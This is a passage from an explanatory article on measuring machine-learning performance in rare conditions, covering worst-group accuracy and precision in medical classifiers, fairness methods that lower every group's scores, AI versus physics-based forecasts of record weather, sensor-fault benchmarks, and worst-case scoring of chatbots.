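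The same trade can be worth making when the illness is the rare label. Another of the datasets is used to predict whether hospital patients will die, based on their clinical notes from the first 48 hours. About 98 in every 1,000 do. By the same calculation, ERM flags 26 of the 98 and raises 17 false alarms. BSoftmax, a method that corrects for how common each label is, flags 75 and raises 208 false alarms. Worst-group accuracy rises from 24.2% to 73.1%, and the precision of the alarms falls from 60.3% to 26.5%. (The summary of results lists 80.4% for ERM on this dataset, which cannot be its worst-group accuracy if it misses almost three-quarters of the deaths.) BSoftmax raises about four extra false alarms for each extra death it predicts. If an alarm only means that a nurse checks on the patient, many hospitals would accept that rate.

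Yang and colleagues call the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision "fundamental", but their results include an exception. When the methods had group labels for Waterbirds, the image-blending method LISA raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 69.1% to 88.7% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 79.5%. The area under the ROC curve also rose, from 91.0% to 97.0%. A model that separates the classes better can improve both scores, but moving only the threshold means giving up some of one to gain the other. The Waterbirds figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used test scores to choose the version of each model.

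### When to stop training

A network's scores change throughout training, so developers save copies, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on validation data. Yang and colleagues tested rules for choosing a checkpoint without group labels. For each rule, they measured how much lower the chosen checkpoint's worst-group accuracy was than that of the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on the test data.

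| Rule | CheXpert | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst label | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Highest area under the ROC curve | −10.4 | −8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −30.9 | −15.0 |

Selecting checkpoints by overall accuracy works badly on CheXpert because it favours those that classify nearly everyone as ill. One method, LDAM, reached 90.0% overall accuracy there but only 36.0% worst-group accuracy. The loss varied widely across models, with a standard deviation of about 25 points.

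The difference is usually smaller than it is on the six datasets. Over all 12, choosing by overall accuracy lost 10.2 points and choosing by the worst label lost 2.4. The worst-label rule works well where the worst group is mostly a rare label, as on CheXpert. It helped less on a set of X-rays pooled from two hospitals, where it lost 6.9 points and choosing by overall accuracy lost 8.2.

These losses reflect only worst-group accuracy. A developer who follows the worst-label rule on CheXpert will likely get a model like DFR's, which has lower precision, and should check precision before using the model.

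### Narrowing the gap by lowering both groups

On CheXpert, some patients' losses came with gains for others. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that fairness methods for image classifiers often cause losses without such gains.

They used the CelebA photographs and trained networks to recognise 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses, bangs or a smile. The two groups were men and women, as labelled in the dataset. They tested seven existing methods, each against an ordinary model with the same code and settings, and averaged the scores over the 13 attributes. One method adds a penalty to the training loss:

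penalty = λ × (average score for men who have the attribute − average score for women who have it)²

It targets the gap in recall, the share of people with an attribute whom the model correctly identifies.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, better-served group | 73.9 | 56.1 |
| Recall, worse-served group | 61.3 | 52.3 |
| Gap in recall | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Accuracy, better-served group | 94.5 | 94.4 |
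| Accuracy, worse-served group | 90.1 | 87.9 |

The gap in recall shrank by more than two-thirds, but recall fell in both groups, and the gap in accuracy grew from 4.3 to 6.6 points. Overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A report that gave only this drop and the smaller gap in recall would make the penalty look worthwhile.

All seven methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, and six also lowered it for the better-served group, with losses of about 0.1 to 5 points. The finding that every group lost is weaker for recall. A method that gives each group its own final classifier raised recall in both groups, from 72.3% to 75.6% and from 57.1% to 66.1%, while lowering accuracy by about 0.6 points in each.

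Zietlow and colleagues explain the result by splitting a model's error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is disagreement among the labels for the same input, bias is error that remains however much the model trains, and variance is the extra error that comes from training on one particular sample. In a simple model, noise and bias dominate, and both appear in the training data, so a method can balance them between groups during training. A large image network can fit every training photograph, and each photograph has only one label, so noise and bias are close to zero. The gap between the groups is then almost entirely a difference in variance, which appears only on new photographs.

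The penalty is therefore close to zero. If the network gives men with glasses an average score of 0.99 and women with glasses 0.98, the squared difference is 0.0001. Group DRO stalls for the same reason when a network has memorised its training images. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that such methods still narrow the test gap because they disturb training, for instance by adding noise to the updates. A classifier that guesses at random has the same recall in both groups, so damage that moves a model towards guessing tends to shrink the gap.

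*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) found a similar loss with logistic regression, which cannot memorise a large dataset. On three samples of US employment data, strengthening a fairness penalty moved the model well away from the Pareto frontier of group losses. High capacity may therefore contribute to levelling down, but it cannot be the only cause.

Zietlow and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving the network more varied training data, using an image generator to blend each photograph with similar ones that share its label. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.4% in the worse-served group without falling in the better-served group. But recall in the worse-served group fell from 61.3% to 59.8%, and the gap in recall widened to 14.3 points. They also defined four groups by sex and attribute together and generated extra images for whichever group was doing worst. This raised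 the lowest accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, but at least one other group lost accuracy, and the average fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

### A 2026 test for levelling down

Tan, Hu and Zhang tested directly for this kind of loss in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026). They compared 13 methods with ERM on seven image datasets, including faces, skin lesions and Waterbirds, each with two groups. Their standard was that no group should do worse than under ERM. They tuned ERM carefully and, for every other method, preferred versions that improved results for both groups on validation data.

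One method could not run on one dataset, which left 90 comparisons on the test data.

| Result compared with ERM | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both groups better | 29 |
| Worse-served group better, other group worse | 9 |
| Both groups worse | 39 |
| Better-served group better, other group worse | 13 |

The most common result was a loss for both groups. Some of these losses are small enough to be chance, since even a method that changed nothing would sometimes appear to make both groups better or both worse. The results are stronger evidence that the methods do not reliably help than that they reliably harm. GapReg, which penalises the gap directly, fits the pattern that Zietlow and colleagues described. Both groups did worse on five datasets, and on none did both do better.

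Results on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs, show why the gap between groups is not enough on its own. The groups are younger and older patients, and the scores are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 88.8 | 4.1 |
| GapReg | 82.6 | 85.6 | 3.1 |
| Bias Mimicking | 86.5 | 89.5 | 3.0 |

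GapReg and Bias Mimicking, which changes how the training examples are sampled, have almost the same gap between groups, but GapReg lowered both groups' scores while Bias Mimicking raised them. On equalised odds, a common measure of how similar the groups' error rates are, GapReg scored 98 out of 100, against 87 for ERM and 86 for Bias Mimicking. A reader who saw only that measure would therefore choose GapReg, the method that harmed both groups.

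The gap can also mislead by widening when neither group does worse. Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and ignores groups. They found that it did at least as well as ERM for both groups on all seven datasets. By their figures, the gap was wider than ERM's on five of them, because the better-served group gained more.

Recent work on X-rays is consistent with this weak link between the gap and overall performance. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of building a classifier on Rad-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. The method with the best overall performance did not consistently have smaller gaps between groups. Its features also carried the most information about race, but that information did not predict the gaps.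 Features from the network's early layers carried the least information about race and produced the largest gaps.

### Can equal but lower performance be justified?

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, distinguish losses that make another group's gain possible from losses that do nothing except reduce a difference. They accept that the former can be justified, for example when a group with low recall gains at some cost in accuracy. Their objection is to the latter, and they give four reasons:

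- it harms people needlessly where performance matters in itself, as in medicine;
- it shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, and can weaken solidarity and add to stigma;
- it does nothing for the disadvantaged groups that equality law and fairness research are meant to help;
- most theories of distributive justice reject it, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that ask for enough for everyone.

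Russell also co-authored the study by Zietlow and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence of how common the problem is. Tan and colleagues are a separate team.

An older, philosophical version of this argument is the "levelling down objection" of Derek Parfit and others. As *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises it, less inequality is not desirable if the only way to get it is to make the better-off worse off. Some egalitarians reply that inequality is bad in itself. Larry Temkin, for example, argues that a more equal outcome can be better in one respect even if it benefits nobody. People can accept this without supporting levelling down, because the outcome can still be worse overall. Few people would accept more missed cancers in both groups for a smaller gap in detection between them.

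Levelling down is easier to justify when it brings a benefit that the scores don't measure. A hospital might withdraw a tool from all patients until it works for everyone, which gives the developer and the well-served patients a reason to press for a better one. A public agency might decide that using a service known to work better for one ethnic group would damage public trust too much to justify the extra accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider levelling down as a means of social change and conclude that it can rarely be justified in practice, partly because developers do not measure or report what such a justification would require. An agency that justifies levelling down by appealing to trust, for example, would need evidence that trust improved. Without that evidence, the certain loss to both groups outweighs the unproven benefit.

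The remedy that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose is a floor, a minimum score that every group must reach. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, apply this to medical images. They train several classifiers on different parts of the data, adjust each on held-out images so that recall reaches a minimum in every group, and let the classifiers vote. With few patients, a floor met on the held-out images may fail on new ones, so they give a formula for the margin:

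required recall = k + z √(k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n))

where k is the floor, m and n are the numbers of ill patients from the smallest group in the held-out and the new data, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If k is 70% and both sets have 50 such patients, recall on the held-out images must reach 85%. With 500 in each, 75% is enough.

A model that labels every patient ill has 100% recall in every group, so a minimum recall needs to be paired with a minimum for either precision or the share of healthy patients the model correctly labels healthy.

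### What a report has to show

A reader can detect levelling down only by comparing every group's score before and after the change, on the same test cases. The average and the gap between groups are not enough, as the GapReg and Bias Mimicking results showed, and neither is the new model's worst score without the old one. If the new model scores lower for one group and the same for the others, the old model was better on group scores, and the report should say what the loss was for. The report should also give at least two measures for each group, such as recall and precision, because accuracy can stay level while recall falls by almost 18 points, as it did for the better-served group in the CelebA photographs.

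Like the gap, measures of spread can miss differences in the worst group's score. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six ways of reducing bias on a large public set of chest X-rays. The standard deviation of the group scores did not differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.32), but the worst group's score did, and one method was clearly last.

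The baseline needs to be well tuned, since almost any method will seem to improve every group's score over a badly tuned model. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the network during training, could change both the overall score and the gap, and that most specialised methods did not significantly beat well-tuned ERM.

The scores also have to come from data that was not used to build the model. DFR improved results for both groups on all seven of Tan and colleagues' validation sets but on only two of the test sets. DFR normally retrains its last layer on validation data, which may explain much of the difference.

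When a system distributes something, the report should include totals as well. Under a legal settlement, Meta agreed to reduce differences between the groups of people who see certain advertisements, such as job and housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system did reduce the differences the settlement measures, but also made the ads more expensive to deliver, so fewer people saw them. The settlement's measures do not require total views to stay the same, so Meta could comply while fewer people learned about the jobs.

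## Record weather and failing sensors: forecasting in rare conditions

A weather service cannot collect more data on record heat the way a hospital can collect more X-rays from a group of patients that a test covers poorly, because record heat is by definition hotter than anything in the earlier data for that place and season. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models with a conventional one under these conditions.

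The AI models are GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. They learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The conventional model, HRES from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), calculates changes in the atmosphere from the laws of physics.

### Heat, cold and wind records in 2020

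For each land grid cell and calendar month, Zhang and colleagues took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the years the models trained on. A later value beyond one of these limits counts as a record, so a mild January day can be a heat record. GraphCast's 2020 version also trained on 2018 and 2019, so some of the records may not have exceeded the extremes in its training data.

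The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each cell separately at midnight and at noon UTC. Heat records were less than 0.1% of the roughly 179 million cases. Zhang and colleagues measured error as the square root of the average squared error, so a model that was off by 10°C on every heat record and by 1°C in every other case would have an overall error of only about 1.04°C.

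Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks), and all three AI models had lower wind errors at nearly all of them. On record-breaking cases, HRES had the lowest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. Ten days ahead, the least accurate model in the plots of Zhang and colleagues had an error of about 4°C over all cases, 8°C on heat records and 10°C on cold records. For wind, the errors were about 1.8 metres per second over all cases and 7 on records. The ranking was the same for 2018.

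The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. For heat records broken by about 6°C, forecasts made two days ahead were up to about 5°C too low. HRES had smaller and more balanced errors. The AI models also predicted fewer records than occurred. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, which a model built on physical equations does not have.

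### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the cases in which an extreme event happened favours forecasters who predict extremes too often. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) and pointed out that the public usually judges forecasts this way, after a disaster. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, and a higher court later acquitted them.

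Suppose that a town's record is 40°C. On every summer day there is a 20% chance of exactly 42°C and an 80% chance of a temperature below 40°C, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. One forecaster gives a 20% chance of 42°C every day, a second always predicts 42°C, and a third never predicts a record. Each receives a daily penalty:

penalty = ∫ (p(z) − o(z))² dz, over all temperatures z above the record

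where p(z) is the forecast chance that the temperature exceeds z, and o(z) is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. On a day that reaches 42°C, the first forecaster's penalty is (0.2 − 1)² × 2 = 1.28. On any other day it is 0.2² × 2 = 0.08.

| Forecaster | Record days only | Other days only | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 42°C | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Always 42°C | 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Never a record | 2.00 | 0 | 0.40 |

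The forecaster who always predicts 42°C gets a perfect score if only record days are counted, but by far the worst score over all days. The forecaster who gives the true chance scores best over all days.

This penalty is the threshold-weighted version of a standard score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the squared differences over all temperatures. The weighted version keeps only the part above a threshold that the tester fixes in advance, but still includes every day in the average. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed it in 2011. An honest forecast gives the lowest expected penalty at each temperature z. If the true chance of exceeding z is q and the forecaster says p, the expected penalty at z is

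q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p = q. If the tester keeps only the days on which the temperature exceeded z, the penalty is (1 − p)², and the best strategy is to say 100% every time.

Lerch and colleagues showed the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. A "perfect" forecaster knows each case's true distribution, an "unconditional" one always predicts the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" shifts the perfect forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations. Lower scores are better.

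| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores best only when the tester discards the other 95% of cases. The threshold-weighted score ranks the forecasters correctly, but it barely separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one because few cases carry much information about the tail. In further simulations, statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the better forecaster than tests based on ordinary scores. The weighted score also ignores differences between forecasts below the threshold, so a tester needs the ordinary score as well.

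### How far the record study is exposed

Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the errors only on records that happened, so that part of their study is open to the objection. This matters more because the three AI models each give a single forecast, and models of this kind are often trained to minimise squared error, as GraphCast was. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40, 42 or 44°C. The ideal forecast is 41°C. On days above 41°C the average outcome is 43°C, so the forecast is 2°C too low, and on days above 43°C it is 3°C too low. The error grows even though the forecast stays the same and the model has no cap on the temperatures it can predict.

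Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this result in *Beyond the record*. Raising the threshold never reduces the average shortfall if the forecaster has the same information. A shortfall that grows with the margin is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot extrapolate.

Selection does not explain why HRES did better, however. HRES produces one possible course of the weather instead of an average, but in the example, a forecast picked at random from the four temperatures would also average 41°C and would, on average, fall just as far short on hot days. HRES must have had better information, a warm bias or a more favourable test.

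Following the usual practice in the field, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis, which is ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the moment a forecast starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored all four models against both references. The table gives errors two days ahead, in °C for temperature and metres per second for wind. Cases count as records based on ERA5.

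| Cases | Scored against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, all | ERA5 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Temperature, all | HRES analysis | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Heat records | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat records | HRES analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind, all | ERA5 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Wind, all | HRES analysis | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
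| Wind records | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind records | HRES analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

When each model is scored against its own reference, temperature errors over all cases are close (0.96 for HRES and 0.98 to 1.08 for the others), but HRES has a much lower error on heat records (0.87 against 1.42 to 1.48). This contrast disappears when all models are scored against the same reference. The AI models have lower errors than HRES both on average and on heat records when the reference is ERA5, and higher errors on both when it is the HRES analysis.

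The wind results hold up better. Measured against ERA5, the AI models have lower errors than HRES on average but higher errors on records, so the average does hide a weakness in rare conditions. However, this result also depends on how the tester selects the cases. In cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a wind record, GraphCast had the lower error against ERA5, at 0.90 compared with 1.11.

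Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and ran checks that do not depend on selecting observed records. HRES did better when they compared how many of each model's forecast records occurred and how many of the actual records each model forecast. It also did better on cases where both it and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record. These checks avoid the selection problem, but all of them scored HRES against its own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored forecasts of whether a heat record would occur against both references. Against ERA5, the AI models had F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.48 and HRES had 0.29. Against the HRES analysis, the AI models had 0.38 to 0.40 and HRES had 0.53.

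These AI models forecast too few wind records, whether ERA5 or the HRES analysis is right. Someone who issues an alert when a single forecast exceeds the old record will therefore issue too few alerts. Two days ahead, GraphCast forecast 1,210 wind records, while ERA5 contained 2,676 and the HRES analysis 5,096. Ten days ahead, FuXi forecast 38 wind records.

### Newer systems that forecast a range of outcomes

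The researcher Leonardo Olivetti told Carbon Brief, a climate news site, that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were already an older generation of models when the study appeared. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, also quotes Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of the study, who expected newer models that produce several possible futures to be more likely to capture record-breaking weather. The study itself, however, argued that these models probably face similar problems because they learn from the same historical data.

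Two studies from October 2026 tested this. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI systems from Google with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 runs of its physics-based model from slightly different starting points. WeatherNext 2 produces 64 forecasts, and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, produces 56. Each system's predicted chance of breaking a record is the share of its forecasts that exceed that record. The comparison also includes a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because weather services rarely use raw output.

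The next table shows the results for heat records over land in 2022. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted chance and what happened, averaged over all cases. The first and last columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the middle column covers lead times from half a day to five days.

| System | Brier score, improvement on the ECMWF ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the set | Records observed for each one forecast |
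|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The corrected ensemble is a real example of the forecaster's dilemma. It missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it predicted about 1.4 records for each one that happened. Looking only at missed records would hide this overprediction. WeatherNext 2 has a much better Brier score, which also counts false alarms.

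WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen beat the ECMWF ensemble in every region. For records in Australia and the southern middle and high latitudes, WeatherGen's advantage was only 1–2%, compared with 9–12% for WeatherNext 2.

These figures again use the HRES analysis as the reference, which favours systems that start from it, as both AI systems and the ECMWF ensemble do. ERA5 and the HRES analysis also differ on which cases are records. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 heat records and the HRES analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI systems had better Brier scores than the ECMWF ensemble on records at noon UTC and worse ones at midnight. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, whose readings neither AI system trained on directly. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the ensemble's at three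 days and 19% better at three and a half. Even so, 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast from the AI systems, compared with 62–63% for the ECMWF ensemble. Some of those misses reflect the difference between a station and the average over a grid cell.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and three other AI ensembles on cold and wind as well as heat, checking the forecasts mainly against ERA5. Two days ahead, all four had better threshold-weighted scores than the ECMWF ensemble on temperature records, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage was 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. On wind records two days ahead, three systems scored 16–19% better than the ECMWF ensemble, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.

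They also split each improvement by whether a record occurred. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat came from cases without a record, where it gave records a lower probability than the ECMWF ensemble did. Its penalty on the heat records that did occur was nearly the same as the ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, since people stop heeding warnings that keep proving wrong, but residents of a town facing record heat would see little difference. For cold records far beyond the old limit, however, WeatherNext 2's average penalty when they occurred was about half the ensemble's.

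The AI systems' relative advantage on heat grew as the threshold rose further above the old record. At two standard deviations above it, their scores for forecasts two days ahead were 55–62% better. Part of this growth comes from the ECMWF ensemble, which predicted such events 8.3 times as often as they appeared in ERA5. Only 28 pairs of grid cell and time reached that level, and several may belong to the same heatwave, so chance has a large influence on these scores.

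Zhang and colleagues' conclusion therefore does not extend to AI forecasts of record temperatures in general. The evidence on wind is less settled, especially at long lead times. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was worse than the ECMWF ensemble on the most extreme wind records, by 5% on the threshold-weighted score and 21% on the Brier score. Both newer studies cover a single year, and neither includes rainfall or WeatherNext 3, which Google's researchers described in September 2026.

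### Forecasting from faulty sensors

A tester has to wait for record weather but can create a sensor fault at any time by altering the data. Scoring only the faulty cases doesn't bias the scores, because the tester chooses them without looking at the outcome. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind, SensorFault-Bench. It uses four sets of hourly records: air pollution in Beijing, the power output of a wind turbine, readings from an electricity transformer, and the occupancy of motorway lanes around San Francisco. A model receives 96 hours of readings and predicts the next 6 or 96 hours.

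The researchers corrupt the readings with one of eight faults and leave the values to be predicted untouched. Four faults change the readings themselves: drift, a weakened signal, noise and sudden spikes. Two stretch or compress time, one freezes a sensor at its last reading, and one deletes data. For each model they report three numbers:

- clean error, the average squared error with intact readings;
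- worst-scenario error, the highest of the model's errors under the eight faults;
- worst-scenario degradation, the worst-scenario error divided by the clean error.

Degradation is a form of retention, the share of ordinary performance a model keeps, and can mislead in the same way. Suppose two models have the following errors.

| Model | Clean error | Worst-scenario error | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
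| First | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 |

The first model has the lower error in both conditions, so it is the better choice for any mixture of clean and faulty hours. The second has the lower ratio of faulty to clean error and so looks more robust, but the ratio is low partly because its error was already high in clean conditions. Subtracting instead of dividing also makes the second look more robust, since its error rises by 0.10 and the first's by 0.20.

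Degradation is still a useful warning about faults worse than those in the test. If each model's error kept growing linearly with the strength of the fault, the two models would have equal error at three times the tested strength, and the second would be better beyond that. The choice is also less obvious if the first model's error under fault is 0.70. The first is then better on average unless faults are present more than 75% of the time.

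Some models in the benchmark have a low degradation ratio but a high error. On the motorway data, a simple rule that repeats the readings from 24 hours earlier has a degradation of only 1.21, but its error is 1.270 on clean data and 1.537 in the worst scenario. PatchTST, the most accurate model on clean data, has a clean error of 0.453, which would have to rise 3.4-fold to match the rule's worst-scenario error. Chronos-2, a general forecasting model that Windmann and colleagues used without training it on these datasets, had the second-lowest degradation on the pollution and turbine data, but its clean error there was no better than that of a rule that repeats the last reading.

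Clean error alone was also a poor guide to robustness. On the turbine data, two models had slightly lower error than GRU, a recurrent network, when readings were intact, but GRU had the lowest worst-scenario error. On the motorway data, PatchTST had the second-highest degradation, and ModernTCN had a lower error than PatchTST when each faced its own worst fault. On the transformer data, a different model led on each of the three measures.

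None of the seven methods for improving robustness helped consistently. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from readings altered to increase its error as much as possible, reduced degradation on the pollution and turbine data, where noise was the worst fault. On the motorway data it lowered the errors but raised the degradation ratio, so a developer who looked only at that ratio would have rejected an improvement. RevIN, which rescales each stretch of readings, lowered the clean error on the transformer and motorway data but raised the average worst-scenario error on all four datasets.

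"Worst scenario" means the worst of eight kinds of fault, each averaged over strengths from mild to severe. A model whose error is 0.2 in the milder half of the range and 1.0 in the severe half would score 0.6. The faults are simulated one at a time, and the benchmark does not estimate how often each occurs in practice. Windmann and colleagues therefore recommend using it to screen models, then testing them on faults recorded in the system where they will run.

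### Estimating a quantity from other sensors

Virtual sensing uses sensor readings to estimate a present quantity that is hard to measure directly, such as heart rate from a wristband or the temperature of a racing tyre. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested models for this on nine datasets, corrupting one sensor at a time with ten kinds of fault at 20 strengths. They report the average error under faults and its ratio to the error without faults. They also report the weakest fault strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which at least one kind of fault on one sensor makes the model no better than always guessing the average of the training data.

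The heart-rate results show why all of these are needed. Errors are in beats per minute, and each clean error is the error under faults divided by the ratio.

| Model | Clean error | Average error under faults | Ratio | Strength at which it is no better than guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 2.4 | 5.3 | 2.19 | 0.45 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 7.4 | 9.7 | 1.31 | never |
| PatchTSMixer | 9.3 | 10.3 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
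| XGBoost | 9.5 | 12.4 | 1.30 | 0.50 |

ModernTCN has the worst ratio in the benchmark on this task, yet its error under faults is lower than PatchTSMixer's error with perfect sensors. PatchTSMixer has the best ratio, but at least one fault made it no better than guessing even at the weakest strength tested. On tyre temperature, ModernTCN's high ratio does indicate a problem. Its error is lower than XGBoost's with perfect sensors (about 2.4 degrees against 3.7) but much higher under faults (11.4 degrees against 4.4).

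Without special training, the tree ensembles XGBoost and CatBoost had the best average ranks for error under faults across all nine datasets. ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data and had the highest average ratio, 2.11. Rankings changed so much between datasets that results from one kind of sensor do little to predict results from another.

Brandt and colleagues also applied three kinds of robustness training to a single transformer network. The changes below are averages over the nine datasets, calculated from the published scores.

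| Training | Ratio | Change in clean error | Change in error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.72 | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 1.25 | +33% | −3% |
| Randomly hiding whole sensors | 1.48 | +27% | +10% |
| Pretraining on simulated faults | 1.27 | +20% | −11% |

All three methods lowered the ratio of error under faults to error with intact sensors, mostly by raising the error with intact sensors. Adversarial training cut the ratio by more than a quarter but the error under faults by only 3%. On heart rate, it lowered the ratio while raising the error both with intact sensors (from 6.9 to 13.1) and under faults (from 12.5 to 15.4). Some fairness methods similarly narrowed the gap between two groups by making both worse off.

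Hiding sensors during training was the least successful method when faults went unnoticed, but it suits systems that can detect a fault. If an operator replaces the faulty sensor's readings with their training average, a model trained this way has an error only 3.4% above its own clean error. That is about 31% above the clean error of the ordinarily trained network, whose error rises by 72% when faults go undetected. Brandt and colleagues rank the models with a fault detector by the ratio of each model's error under faults to its own clean error. Hiding sensors ranked first on every dataset, but the ratio does not show which model has the lowest error.

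## Chatbots and software agents: the worst of several tries

Someone testing a language model can change a question in many ways without changing the right answer. A rewording is one environment, and a translation into Spanish is another. For a software agent, a language model that carries out tasks through programs such as a web browser, a redesigned website is also an environment.

Repeated runs are different because nothing changes between them. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly a minute later. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is how consistent a model's choices are over repeated runs of one prompt, from perturbation stability, which is how consistent they are when irrelevant details of the prompt change.

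A model's answers can vary between runs even without deliberate randomness. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) set models to always pick the most likely next word and gave them 902 school maths questions in 6,596 wordings. When it ran four models again with the same settings, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed. A single run therefore does not show how often a model succeeds on a given task. To measure that, *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each of its data science prompts about 100 times.

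### Worst try and worst condition

Two low-end scores are easy to confuse. The all-tries score is the share of tasks that the system solves on every try. It takes the worst result for each task and then averages over the tasks. The worst-condition score averages over the tasks within each condition, such as one wording or one website design, and then takes the lowest of those averages. If x_ij is 1 when the system solves task i on try or in condition j and 0 when it does not, and there are n tasks, then

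average of the worst results = (1/n) Σ_i min_j x_ij

worst average = min_j (1/n) Σ_i x_ij

A tester can also apply the first formula to conditions, which gives the share of tasks that the system solves in every condition. Here is an invented example.

| Task | Original wording | Reworded | In Spanish | Solved in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a bill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Convert a time zone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
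| Count the names in a list | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sort some dates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The worst-condition score is 75%, but the model solves only 25% of the tasks in all three conditions. If it had failed the same task in every condition, both figures would be 75%. The second figure, which is the average of each task's worst result, can never be higher than the first, because a task's worst result is no better than its result in any particular condition.

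A user who writes only in Spanish is always in the same column of the table, so the worst-condition score describes the users who get the worst results. A company that wants to promise all its customers that a task will work needs the 25% figure.

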